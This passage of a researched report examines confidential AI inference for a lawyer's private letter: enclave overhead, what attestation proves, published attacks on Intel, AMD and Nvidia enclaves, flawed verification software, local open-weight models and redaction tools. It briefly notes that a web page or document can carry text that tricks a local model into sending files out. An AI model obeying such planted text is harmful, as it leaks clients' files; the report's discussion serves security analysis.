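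Results vary more for busy servers. Biderman and colleagues found that overhead rose significantly once a batch reached 32 requests. In Nvidia's tests, overhead on short prompts peaked at 128 simultaneous requests and then fell. Some of the difference may come from software, because Nvidia's engineers and outside developers had changed the serving program to launch work in larger bundles and to stop waiting for each token to travel back to the main processor. A company that runs an older version might see more overhead than Nvidia did.

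Confidential mode also slows data transfer between the main processor and the graphics processor, which is the other main source of overhead. A job that constantly feeds new data to the graphics processor can therefore leave it idle. Chat is mostly unaffected, because a prompt is small compared with the computation it sets off.

The overhead is harder to determine when several graphics processors share a model. They exchange data throughout the computation, and Blackwell servers encrypt that traffic. Nvidia's figures must include some of the resulting overhead, because Qwen3.5's weights take roughly 400 gigabytes in the format Nvidia used, more than one processor can hold. However, Nvidia did not report it separately, and the other two teams each used only one graphics processor.

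Attestation takes longer than any of these delays but happens rarely. It took about two seconds in OpenPcc's tests and two to six seconds at the start of each chat in tests by Biderman and colleagues. OpenPcc's laptop program reuses a successful check until it expires, so if 100 requests share one check, it adds an average of about 22 milliseconds per request.

OpenPcc's low overhead figures also depend on the baseline, an unprotected system that already sent requests through a gateway. In the heaviest setting, that gateway and its message format cut each user's output speed from 63 tokens a second to 26 with no protection switched on. The OpenPcc paper treats this as overhead that any such service would have. That is reasonable, but a well-tuned commercial service would lose less speed there, so encryption would account for a larger share of the total overhead. All the test machines also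 ran on one physical computer, so the results leave out the delay of a real network and relay.

### Debugging, updates and memory

The operational overhead is harder to measure. When an ordinary chatbot fails on certain prompts, engineers can read the logs. Apple gave PCC no general logging system, and only counts and messages that reviewers approved beforehand can leave a server. Meta acknowledges that finding faults "remains a challenge" in such systems, because a careless error message can leak the text it describes, so it filters its logs to let out only permitted lines. If the lawyer's letter crashed the model, an engineer might learn of the crash but could not see the letter's contents.

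Repairs also take longer. An engineer at an ordinary service can log in to a failing machine and change it. In PCC the change has to go through a new signed build, and phones won't use a server running that build until it is in the log. Neither Apple nor Meta has published how much time this adds.

For some uses, the lack of a cache adds more overhead than encryption. OpenPcc erases its intermediate numbers after every reply, so the model has to reprocess the whole conversation each turn. If a chat grows by 500 tokens a turn, a service with a cache has processed about 5,000 tokens after ten turns. A service without one has processed 27,500 (500 + 1,000 + 1,500 and so on up to 5,000), or five and a half times as many. The percentages in the table don't include this extra work because they come from timing single requests.

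Enclaves can keep a cache if the designers accept some risk. Phala's catalogue offers cached input for Kimi K3.1 Pro at a tenth of the normal price. But caching keeps traces of the prompt in memory for longer, and *OpenPcc* cites research in which caches shared between users leaked their prompts.

Confidential inference also limits features that depend on stored data. An assistant that forgets everything at the end of a session can't recall a client's preferences or continue on a laptop what the user began on a phone. Google plans to add memory to Private AI Compute by keeping the data in encrypted storage and the keys only on the user's devices. For Gemini to use the data, the device will connect to an enclave, which will decrypt it, answer the request, save anything new and re-encrypt the data. Google has described the design and possible uses but has not yet released features built on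 it.

Providers lose data they could have used for training or advertising. According to Fried, Meta expects to fund Muse through paid plans and a small fee on transactions, because the agent won't supply the information that supports Meta's usual targeted advertising. Customers can also lose record-keeping features. Meta's announcement of Incognito Chat does not mention audit logs or legal holds, which preserve documents for a lawsuit, and TechRepublic advises businesses to get answers about these in writing. A law firm that must keep records of its work on the settlement would have to save its own copy of the conversation.

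## What attestation proves and who must still be trusted

When the lawyer's laptop accepts an attestation, it has confirmed one narrow fact. Someone with a key that traces back to a chip maker has signed a statement containing an approved measurement. Companies that sell confidential inference usually draw a much larger conclusion, that nobody else can read the prompt. That conclusion needs five more assumptions:

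1. The chip makers' signing keys are still secret.
2. The hardware isolates the enclave as designed.
3. The software that the measurement identifies does not leak prompts.
4. The list of approved software is honest.
5. The lawyer's own device really carries out the check.

Each of these has failed at least once in work published in 2025 and 2026.

### The signing keys

Every TDX attestation from an Intel server depends on that server's certification key, which is held by one small program written by Intel. Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted such a key from a server that had all its security updates and that Intel's system rated as fully trusted (*TEE.fail*, 2026). They first disclosed the attack in October 2025.

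The attacker must control the server's operating system and have physical access to the machine, to place a listening device between the processor and its memory. Earlier researchers had put the price of such equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron.

The device reads only encrypted data. But in server memory, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can tell when a value repeats, which can reveal a secret. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers did not have this weakness. Intel accepted it in the server version as part of raising protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

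With the stolen key, the researchers could sign an attestation for any software on any computer. They also found they could present an Nvidia attestation from a different machine as their own. They then ran a chatbot interface built with Phala's software without an enclave, and it still passed Nvidia's check.

An attacker therefore doesn't have to touch the server that normally handles the lawyer's letter. A key from one genuine processor, perhaps bought second-hand, can make a machine in the attacker's own office pass the laptop's check. The attacker would still have to get the letter sent there, which a dishonest provider could easily do. If the laptop accepts any genuine Intel processor, a key from the least well guarded one in the world is enough to defeat its check.

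AMD's keys have leaked too. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root seed from Milan, AMD's third generation of EPYC server processors. AMD derives a chip's signing keys from this seed, with a different key for each firmware version. Anyone with the seed can therefore sign as if the chip were running the latest, repaired firmware.

In March 2026 the researcher Mark Ermolov announced the extraction of a root key from Gemini Lake, a low-power Intel consumer chip, according to Unmitigated Risk's *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026), an essay by a security engineer who uses enclaves in production. Intel burned the key into the chip, so no update can replace it. Nobody has shown the same attack on Intel's current server chips.

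Apple would not need to steal a key to fake an attestation in its original Private Cloud Compute. Trail of Bits' *PCC*, a review written within days of the June 2024 announcement, argued that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". The review otherwise rated the design highly, but it was based on Apple's blog post, before any code was available.

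Apple's two-vendor rule addresses much of this for its servers at Google, but TEE.fail shows that two signatures help only if the checker confirms that both come from the same machine. The researchers passed Intel's check with a stolen key and Nvidia's with a borrowed attestation.

The other defence is to accept only some genuine chips. Apple's hardware ledger does this for its Google fleet. Chuang and colleagues recommend that users accept only machines that are provably in a secure data centre, or only individual processors on an approved list, and they report that several blockchain projects are building both. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that the organisation responsible for a set of machines should vouch for them. All of these work against a genuine chip in an attacker's office, but they also make the lawyer depend on whoever keeps the list.

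### Physical access to the memory

TEE.fail only monitored memory traffic, but two other attacks interfere with it. Battering RAM, which researchers disclosed in 2025, uses a device that costs about $50. The Hacker News (2025) reported that on Intel machines the attack let the attacker read and alter an enclave's plaintext, and that on AMD machines it bypassed an earlier fix and could plant a backdoor in a protected virtual machine. According to SecurityWeek, it works only on DDR4, an older generation of server memory.

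*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) brought this kind of attack to DDR5, the memory current servers use. The parts cost $159, and an intruder can install the device in minutes. The attacker must also control the host's software, but can do everything else remotely after that one visit. The attack works because the processor can confirm that memory is encrypted but not that it is current, so old data still decrypts normally. Cryptographers call the missing guarantee freshness.

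With TDX in its default mode, the researchers read a victim's virtual machine in plaintext and then restored its original state. The victim's attestation status did not change, so a laptop checking it before or after the attack would have found nothing wrong. A stronger optional mode prevents this, but even in that mode the researchers could give their own rogue virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one, and the processor then signed a valid report for it. DDRop also affects AMD's SEV-SNP. The researchers told Intel and AMD before publishing.

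Intel and AMD do not dispute findings of this kind, but they don't promise protection against the attacks. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation, for the same reason. Intel, AMD and Arm had all responded to Battering RAM the same way. Chuang and colleagues expect these attacks to stay possible for the foreseeable future because Intel told them that no update could change the memory encryption in existing processors.

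AMD sometimes repairs flaws it considers out of scope. In December 2025 it released fixes for an attack on its security processor that required physical access, and in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* it called them an extra layer of defence.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a company white paper published two months before TEE.fail, lists protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal but puts "sophisticated" ones out of scope. Its example of a basic attack is a device that intercepts data on a memory bus, which is what Chuang and colleagues built. But the white paper leaves the main processor's memory, which TEE.fail attacked, to Intel's and AMD's protections. A customer who rents a confidential Nvidia server therefore still relies on Intel or AMD to protect that memory, and both exclude such attacks.

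The graphics processors add gaps of their own. When a confidential virtual machine uses eight Hopper processors, such as H100s, the traffic between them is unencrypted, whereas Blackwell processors encrypt it. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia's driver encrypts the contents of its messages to the graphics processor but not the bookkeeping data around them. They concluded that the confidential mode secures the bulk of the data "but not always the context around it". This leak does not show that anyone could read the contents of the messages.

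Intel's *Breaking the Root of Trust* stated that outsiders had found no breaks in the basic security guarantees of Intel's latest platforms, and that side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a computation's traces, are often impractical. The first claim seems to leave out physical attacks. Intel's notice on TEE.fail covers its Xeon 6 processors, and DDRop came later.

The exclusion of physical attacks matters because the company that owns the data centre has the easiest physical access to the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways an attacker might get to a server: as an insider such as a technician, by tampering with parts before delivery, or by legal compulsion. A guarded building stops most outsiders but not its owner, and a large part of an enclave's purpose is to hide data from that owner. Chuang and colleagues advise that users "must ensure they trust their cloud".

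The same exclusion affects the model's owner. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's standard for the models most worth stealing requires an enclave with protections against physical attacks. A processor whose maker excludes such attacks from its security guarantees probably could not meet that requirement without other safeguards around it.

### Attacks from the host's software

Some attacks require control of the software that hosts the virtual machine, but no device or physical access to the server. The cloud company always has that control, and a skilled intruder might gain it.

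The attack most relevant to private chat is TDXRay, by researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google. According to Unmitigated Risk, they reconstructed users' prompts word for word from a language model running inside an encrypted TDX virtual machine, without breaking any encryption. Before a model can process text, a program looks up each word or fragment in a dictionary. The host could see which parts of the dictionary the processor read, which was enough to recover the text.

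AMD reviewed the paper for effects on its own chips and, in *TDXRay*, classed the techniques as known, documented and outside its threat model. It recommended that developers write code whose behaviour does not depend on secret data, which leaves the fix to the software's developers. Of two services running on identical hardware, one might expose the lawyer's letter to this attack while the other did not. Only someone who had studied the code could tell the difference from the measurement.

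*Mior* (2026), one of two attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP made public in November 2026, lets a malicious host read and change a protected machine's memory and forge valid attestation reports. It exploits a weakness in how the processor sets up its protections at startup. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the server's startup firmware, and a plug-in device such as a graphics card, which an AI server already has. The attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts on the one processor model tested, from AMD's Zen 5 generation. The researchers think two earlier generations may also be vulnerable.

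The second attack, *SKYFALL*, recovers data that a protected machine leaves behind inside the processor. A team from ETH Zurich and Google used it to obtain a disk-encryption key. The team had altered the test machine to pause while the key was exposed, so a real attack would be harder.

AMD treated both Skyfall and Mior as flaws to repair. The Mior paper points out that customers are not supposed to trust the startup firmware under AMD's own threat model, so AMD could hardly call the attack out of scope. AMD dates its first fixes to August 2026, and it planned to send server makers the remaining firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. Cloud companies then have to get the update from their server maker and install it. In early December, some machines that pass attestation are probably still vulnerable to Mior.

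Attestation can help identify machines that have not yet received a security fix. After Google researchers found a way to load malicious low-level code onto AMD processors, AMD released a fix that a protected machine can confirm through attestation. Services and laptops can then refuse unrepaired hardware, but only if someone sets that rule, and OpenPcc's prototype does not. Unmitigated Risk cites 2022 research that found vulnerable Intel machines kept their trusted status months after the flaws became public.

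### The measured software

A program with a valid attestation can still leak data. *Is private inference real yet?*, an independent public registry of enclave services, found a clear case in May 2026. The registry automatically checks each service's attestation every day and also does manual audits.

The case involved open-weight models sold under Phala's name through a service called RedPill. The Intel report and the graphics processor's separate attestation were valid, and the encryption key belonged to the machine that produced the Intel report. But the enclave ran a development version of its operating system with remote login built in. A startup script, which was part of the measured software, installed a login key supplied by the operator. The operator could therefore log in with full control of the machine that held the plaintext.

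The measurement correctly identified this software, so a laptop's checks would pass. The registry's reviewers wrote that "no client-side check can close this". They added that switching to the production version, which has no remote login, would solve the problem without other changes, but that the company had not yet done so. The reviewers found a way in but did not report that anyone had used it.

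The reviewers rate services as Stage 0 or Stage 1, with Stage 1 the better rating. Tinfoil earned Stage 1 after an audit confirmed that no setting its operator controls could affect the path of the prompt. Models served by Chutes, another company available through RedPill, got Stage 0 because Chutes published too little evidence to judge.

The automated results are less informative than the audits. Only one of 22 entries in the registry's table passed every automated check, but many of the others failed because a server timed out, an address did not work or a service supplied no evidence in the expected form. All of Tinfoil's entries failed, even though Tinfoil did well in the audit. The table mostly shows how hard it still is for an outsider to collect the evidence.

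Even without a deliberate backdoor, the software in an enclave can have bugs. The enclave protects its contents from the host, but it has to accept requests from strangers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could take over the enclave with a request written to exploit a mistake in the code that reads incoming data. They also warn that any of the large software libraries AI models use could contain a flaw.

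Apple tries to contain such bugs on its Google servers. A separate process reads each request first, and the system frequently restarts the shared software that runs the model. A second confidential virtual machine holds the attested keys and receives no outside input, so an attacker who took over the model-serving software would not automatically get the keys. Apple also plans to give researchers in its bug bounty programme access to live servers in a research mode.

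Trail of Bits raised two further doubts about what happens inside Apple's enclaves. Outsiders can't judge how much Apple's approved log entries reveal unless Apple publishes which fields they contain. Apple's graphics chips had also received less scrutiny in AI work than Nvidia's. LeftoverLocals, a flaw Trail of Bits had discovered, let one program read the output of a language model that another program was running on the same graphics processor. It affected some Apple chips but no Nvidia ones. Trail of Bits thought Apple's measures to stop an attacker from steering a chosen person's requests to a particular machine might limit the danger, because the attacker would have to share a machine with that person.

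### The approved list

Even when the software is trustworthy, attestation gives no protection if the list of approved measurements is wrong or nobody checks against it. The registry reports an example at NEAR AI, which sells access to open-weight models in enclaves. NEAR's gateway checks the attestation of each machine behind it, but in the version reviewed, the setting that holds the list of approved software was empty. Any up-to-date TDX machine would have passed, whatever it was running.

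NEAR still received Stage 1, on condition that the customer connects with a strict program. NEAR records every change to its software on a public blockchain, so the customer's program can keep its own list of approved software and refuse to connect after a change until someone has reviewed it. The customer then controls the list instead of the provider, but has to review the changes or pay someone to do it.

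Key servers have the same weakness. The registry's reviewers rated Phala's key server Stage 0, along with most of the gateways that rely on the same software. The operators could change the software without changing its label, kept no log of updates and had not commissioned an outside review. Anyone relying on an enclave that gets its keys from such a server must also trust the people who can alter the server.

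An honest list is also hard to compile, because the laptop needs the correct measurement for every combination of firmware, startup software and operating system that a service uses. According to Unmitigated Risk, few manufacturers publish these values, although standards for doing so exist. It cites a survey by the research firm IDC in which 84% of IT leaders named checking attestations as their main obstacle to adopting confidential computing. Apple avoids much of this difficulty by controlling all the software itself, but a small company that builds its service from other firms' parts cannot.

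A list of the software that servers run does not show which machine will receive a user's request. Apple tries to let researchers check its choice of servers statistically, so they could notice if one person's requests kept going to the same few machines. Trail of Bits argued that an attacker who controlled both a server and the load balancer could fake those statistics unless auditors measured the network traffic directly.

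### The check on the user's device

The lawyer relies on an app on the laptop to check attestations, and the app can do it badly. The registry's reviewers found that Phala's published checking software decoded the signed results from Intel's and Nvidia's services without verifying the signatures, so a forged result would have passed. The registry's own checks used the same software, which its reviewers list as a limitation.

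Faulty instructions can undermine verification just as faulty code can. Venice, another private AI service, publishes a guide that AI agents can follow to connect to it. According to the registry, the guide names the wrong encryption protocol, links to a page that does not exist and leaves out all the standard verification steps. An agent that followed it would trust whatever key the server first presented.

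A careful client can catch changes that the provider does not disclose. On 5 May 2026, a strict client that compared the attested model's name with the requested one found that a request for DeepSeek-V3.1 had gone to Qwen3.5 instead, a change the service had not announced.

An attestation check can succeed even when the user's data is going to a different machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestation to the ordinary encrypted web connection. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented an attack in which the user's device verifies a genuine server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp was among the affected systems. The group that writes the relevant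 internet standard is now adding formal verification, meaning mathematical proofs that a protocol has the properties its designers want.

In OpenPcc's prototype, the laptop instead encrypts the letter to a key named in the attestation itself. The finding about attested TLS shows that designers can easily prove that a server passed attestation without proving that the user's data went to that server. It does not show that OpenPcc's arrangement fails.

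The customer must also trust the company that wrote the app, which is usually the provider, the party that the enclave is meant to exclude. A provider could send one customer an updated app that skips the check. This would be especially easy with a chat service in a web browser, since the browser downloads the code again on later visits. A law firm with technical staff can reduce this risk by using a client program that someone other than the provider has written or inspected. Attestation also doesn't cover the laptop, where malware could copy the letter before it is encrypted.

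### The remaining parties and what they could do

The table lists the parties the lawyer must still trust when using a well-designed enclave service. With an ordinary chatbot service, the lawyer has only the provider's word for almost all of this.

| Party | What the lawyer relies on it for | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Intel or AMD, and usually Nvidia | sound chips, secret signing keys, timely repairs | attestations from independent vendors, tied to one machine |
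| The data-centre owner | not tampering with servers, installing updates | guarded sites, records of approved hardware, random choice of server |
| The authors of the enclave's software | code that does not leak | public code, reproducible builds, audits, bug bounties |
| The keepers of logs, approved lists and key servers | the same honest list for everyone | outside monitors, customers' own lists |
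| The author of the app on the laptop | a check that actually takes place | open or independently written client software |

In most designs, a serious failure by any one of these parties can expose the letter, although some failures are much harder to cause than others.

With attestation, three common risks become much smaller. An engineer at the provider can no longer read a user's prompt in a log or debugging tool, because neither is supposed to exist. An intruder with a stolen staff password would also need a flaw in the enclave or control of the host to read it. A provider can't quietly start storing prompts, since the changed software would have to appear in the public log. This last protection is weaker if nobody reads the public log or if the provider also controls the app.

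Against a determined opponent with access to the hardware, the protection is much weaker. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, says it aims to make reading an enclave's data "not an economically or logically viable attack". The equipment for attacks such as TEE.fail and DDRop is cheap, so the remaining obstacle is gaining access. The other side in the lawyer's settlement would have to get someone into a guarded data centre, take control of the host's software and, if the service spreads requests at random, guess which server would receive the letter. Few litigants could do that. The data-centre owner already controls the building and the host, though it would risk its business if anyone found out. A chip maker that helped an attacker could sign whatever attestation the attacker wanted.

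Unmitigated Risk counts more than 50 published attacks on enclaves since 2017 but still recommends using them, because each attack is substantially harder than reading the memory of an unprotected server. That judgement is reasonable for the settlement letter, but less so for a dissident's chat history or for anyone whose likely opponent is a state that can pressure the data-centre owner or the chip maker.

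## Local models, redaction and anonymous access

A lawyer who doesn't want to depend on a provider, cloud company or attestation service can keep the letter in the office by running an open-weight model there. Software can also confirm which model wrote the reply by comparing a fingerprint of the downloaded file with the one the developer published. But the strongest models cannot be downloaded, and the strongest downloadable ones need far more memory than an office computer has.

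### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score on the Progress Index, a continuous scale of capability that the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

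The lag depends on the day it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. An average is steadier, and in May the research group Epoch AI found, using its own index, that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January. The lag is longer for some skills, at six to seven months for hacking and about seven for reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, according to *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's findings.

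The frontier moved a long way during that three-month lag. In October, Artificial Analysis replaced several tests in its Intelligence Index, and 60% of the index now rests on private questions or answers. The best hosted model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Developers can't train models on unpublished questions, so practice on public tests may explain some of the earlier closeness. The new tests are also harder, which could widen the gap by itself. The table gives the October results on four of the new tests.

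| Test | What it measures | Leading hosted model | Top open-weight result given |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 expert-level exam questions | Claude Opus 5.5, 68% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 37% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | scientific research tasks carried out by an agent | GPT-6 Astra, 63% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 34% |
| CritPt v2, hard questions | research-level physics | GPT-6 Astra, 72% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 45% |
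| FrontierCode 2.0 | code changes good enough for a project to accept | Claude Opus 5.5, 46% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 28% |

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, which was higher than any hosted model. But hosted models' overall lead has since grown. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives that model, released in November, 65 points on the Intelligence Index, compared with 46 for Kimi.

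For a law firm, a model's performance on documents matters more than its performance on physics. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 led the open-weight Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, by 92 Elo points on a test of professional knowledge work, which means it would win about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. Long files are a bigger problem for open-weight models. On a test of finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%.

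### Models that fit on one machine

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich von Modellen mit offenen Gewichten*, a comparison of open-weight models. Stored at four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. A top gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 44 cards.

One graphics card can hold Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with 27 billion parameters that Alibaba released in August 2026. Developers often shrink a model by rounding its parameters, a step called quantisation, which makes the model slightly less accurate. One popular quantised version of Qwen 3.8 27B is a 17-gigabyte file, or about five bits per parameter.

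The model's score depends heavily on the test. On the older Intelligence Index it scored 52, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and one point behind two open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). On the new index it scores 20. That falls to 10 without reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it answers (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8 27B*).

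In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a model on a single RTX 5090, a gaming card then priced under $2,500, matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the lag in real use might be longer, because developers more often tune small models to particular tests. A year later Willison, a programmer who writes about running models at home, thought Qwen 3.8 27B would have competed with the best proprietary models of the previous summer. The score of 20 suggests that a lag of one year is optimistic.

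A local model's speed depends mainly on how fast the computer can read its memory, because it has to read every weight the model uses to write each token. A computer that reads 500 gigabytes a second can therefore write at most about 29 tokens a second with a 17-gigabyte model file. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, got 15 to 30 tokens a second on an Apple laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory and on a DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop computer for AI.

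Some models, like Kimi K2, avoid the limit by using only some of their weights for each token. Qwen 3.6 35B has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time. The software company Quesma measured it at 85 to 105 tokens a second on the same kind of laptop, compared with 17 to 32 for a 27-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights. The faster figures come from a technique in which a predictor that needs little computation guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks them together.

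| Set-up | Model | Memory | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M5 Max laptop, 128 GB | Qwen 3.8 27B | 17 GB file | 15 to 30 |
| Apple M5 Max laptop, 128 GB | Qwen 3.6 35B | 37 to 45 GB | 85 to 105 |
| Apple M5 Max laptop, 128 GB | DeepSeek V4 Flash, heavily rounded | 103 GB | 33 |
| Server with several data-centre processors | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 276 GB at four bits (calculated) | 171 (hosted services) |
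| Server with many data-centre processors | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1,400 GB at four bits (calculated) | 30 (hosted services) |

At 15 to 30 tokens a second, a 500-token reply takes 17 to 33 seconds, which is faster than most people read. The wait is much longer if the model reasons before answering. Willison asked Qwen 3.8 27B to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. At its default setting, the model wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning first and took 21 minutes. With reasoning off, it took just over two minutes, but the bicycle frame was the wrong shape and the pelican's feet missed the pedals. The lawyer must likewise choose between a quick edit of the letter and a slower, more careful one.

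### The cost compared with hosted use

Running a model locally rarely saves money. Alibaba's hosted version of Qwen 3.8 27B costs $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, so a 1,000-token letter with a 1,000-token reply costs about a third of a cent. A $2,500 graphics card would have to process about 700,000 such letters to pay for itself, even ignoring the cost of electricity and the rest of the computer. At 30 tokens a second, that would take nine months of running nonstop. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, so the same letter would cost 4.8 cents, and more with the model's reasoning included. But the card can replace Fable only for work the small model does well enough.

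Running the strongest open-weight models on a firm's own servers costs more. Willison mentions half a million dollars for data-centre hardware. At Phala's price for Kimi K3.1 Pro, that would buy 50 billion output tokens from a model already running in enclaves.

Keeping a local system running also takes work. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, 27% named infrastructure costs as a challenge with open-source models and 23% named the difficulty of deploying, hosting or scaling them. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Mozilla champions open source, so it has little reason to exaggerate these problems. The survey also found that developers were 12 percentage points less likely to get open models into finished products than closed ones.

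### What still leaves the device

The program that runs a local model can send data to other services, even though the model's weights, which are a file of numbers, cannot. If the lawyer asks a local assistant to find similar settlements, and the assistant searches the web for the client's name and the type of dispute, the search company receives both. Connected email, calendars and document stores also receive whatever the assistant sends them.

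An assistant can also read far more than the user typed. Willison connected Qwen 3.8 27B to a coding program and asked a four-word question about how a piece of software handled logins, and the model opened a series of files to answer it. In a law firm, those files could belong to other clients. A web page or incoming document can also contain text written to trick the model into sending files out, and a small model may be easier to trick.

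Many of these programs can call hosted models as easily as local ones. Willison gave the same pelican prompt to a much larger Qwen model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosted models. A single setting may therefore determine whether a prompt stays on the machine. Prompts can't leave a machine while it is disconnected from the network, but the model can't search the web either. Willison's laptop was offline when the model built a working tool for labelling photographs.

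Running a model locally does not protect against an attacker who already has access to the laptop. Malware can read the letter as the lawyer types it, and someone who steals or seizes an unlocked machine can read any saved chats. There is also no provider to monitor for misuse.

### A provider's model in the customer's building

Some customers want to use a leading closed model without sending text to its owner. In 2025 Google offered to let them run Gemini in an enclave in their own data centres. A law firm running Gemini in its own building can already read its own letters, so the enclave protects Google's weights from being copied by the firm rather than keeping the letters private.

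When the customer owns the server instead of a cloud company, a physical attack such as TEE.fail or DDRop threatens the model rather than the lawyer's letter. Chip makers still promise no protection against such attacks, so a provider may be reluctant to install its most valuable model in a building it does not control.

The firm still has to read the contract closely. A provider might want usage records for billing, remote access for repairs, or a regular connection to confirm the licence, and any of these could leak text if badly designed. A machine with no outside connection avoids the problem, but someone has to bring it new versions of the model. By Raschka's measure, an installed frontier model loses its lead over the best model the firm could have downloaded after three months without an update.

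### Dividing the work with a hosted model

A small local model can also keep and read the documents, and ask a stronger hosted model for help. In Minions, a version by Biderman and colleagues at Stanford, the hosted model plans the work and combines the results without ever seeing the full documents. They report that this cut the cost of the hosted model by a factor of 5 to 30 with little or no loss of quality.

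Their research paper shows that the largest saving reduced quality. In the simplest version, the two models exchange messages, and only the local one reads the documents. This cut hosted costs about 30-fold, but the pair reached only 87% of the performance the hosted model achieved alone. The small model had trouble following instructions with several steps and reasoning over long texts. In the second version, the hosted model breaks the task into small questions about short passages, and the local model answers them in parallel. This reached 97.9% of the hosted model's performance and cut hosted costs 5.7-fold.

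Suppose the lawyer wants to know whether any of 40 contracts lets the other side cancel early. The hosted model might write one narrow question for each section of each contract. The local model would answer them and send back the few relevant clauses. Most of the text would stay in the office, but the provider would still receive those clauses, probably the most sensitive ones, and would learn the purpose of the search.

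The Stanford team designed Minions to save money, and the savings do not measure privacy. Sending a thirtieth of the text can leak more than a thirtieth of the secrets, because a secret such as the lowest amount a client would accept fits in one or two tokens. Most of the feedback came from users asking whether they could chat privately with a hosted model, which led the team to build its enclave prototype.

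The method also suits finding a clause, which needs only a small part of each document, better than editing. To make the second paragraph of the settlement letter firmer, a model needs the whole paragraph, so either the local model edits it or the hosted model receives it in full.

### Removing names before sending

Redaction means removing the sensitive details from a text and sending the rest. OpenAI has released an open-weight model for this, Privacy Filter, which has 1.5 billion parameters and uses 50 million of them at a time. It is small enough to run on the user's own machine, so the original text doesn't have to leave that machine to be redacted.

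Privacy Filter is a language model that OpenAI retrained to label text instead of writing it. Older tools search for fixed patterns, such as the shape of a phone number. Privacy Filter reads up to 128,000 tokens in one pass and labels each one. A second step joins the labelled tokens into complete names or numbers, so that the filter doesn't mask only half a surname. The labels cover eight kinds of information: private people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

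On a standard test, after OpenAI corrected errors in the test's answers, the filter found 98.08% of the personal information, and 96.79% of what it masked was really personal. These are good scores, but one missed surname is enough to identify the client. If the filter has a 98% chance of catching each personal detail, independently of the others, it misses at least one in about a third of letters that contain 20.

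The filter can do much worse on unfamiliar text. In one OpenAI test on a specialised type of document, its combined score rose from 54% to 96% after further training. OpenAI advises human review for legal, medical and financial work, and says the filter is not an anonymisation tool. A law firm would need to test it on its own letters and perhaps train it on them.

Even with perfect labelling, the filter would leave the lowest acceptable amount in the settlement letter, because none of its eight labels covers sums of money. It also has no label for companies or job titles. In OpenAI's sample email, the filter masks the names, launch date and contact details, but a reader can still see that a product launch is coming and that someone has revised the schedule.

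The text left after redaction can still identify a person. A redacted letter might be about a dentist in a city of a million people. If one resident in 1,000 is a dentist, there are 1,000 candidates. If one dentist in 50 is in a dispute with a former business partner, 20 remain. If one in 20 of those recently opened a second practice, only one is left, even though the letter names no one. A stranger might not know these facts, but the other side in the dispute would, and a local newspaper might.

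Removing more detail makes the answer worse. In the sample email, the filter gives the sender and the recipient the same label, so a model processing the result could not distinguish the two people. In a settlement letter, that would mix up the client and the opponent. The software around the filter could instead call them Person 1 and Person 2, keep the list of real names on the laptop, and put the names back into the reply. Placeholders don't work for facts that the advice depends on, such as the approximate amount of an offer when a lawyer asks whether it is reasonable.

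### Hiding who is asking

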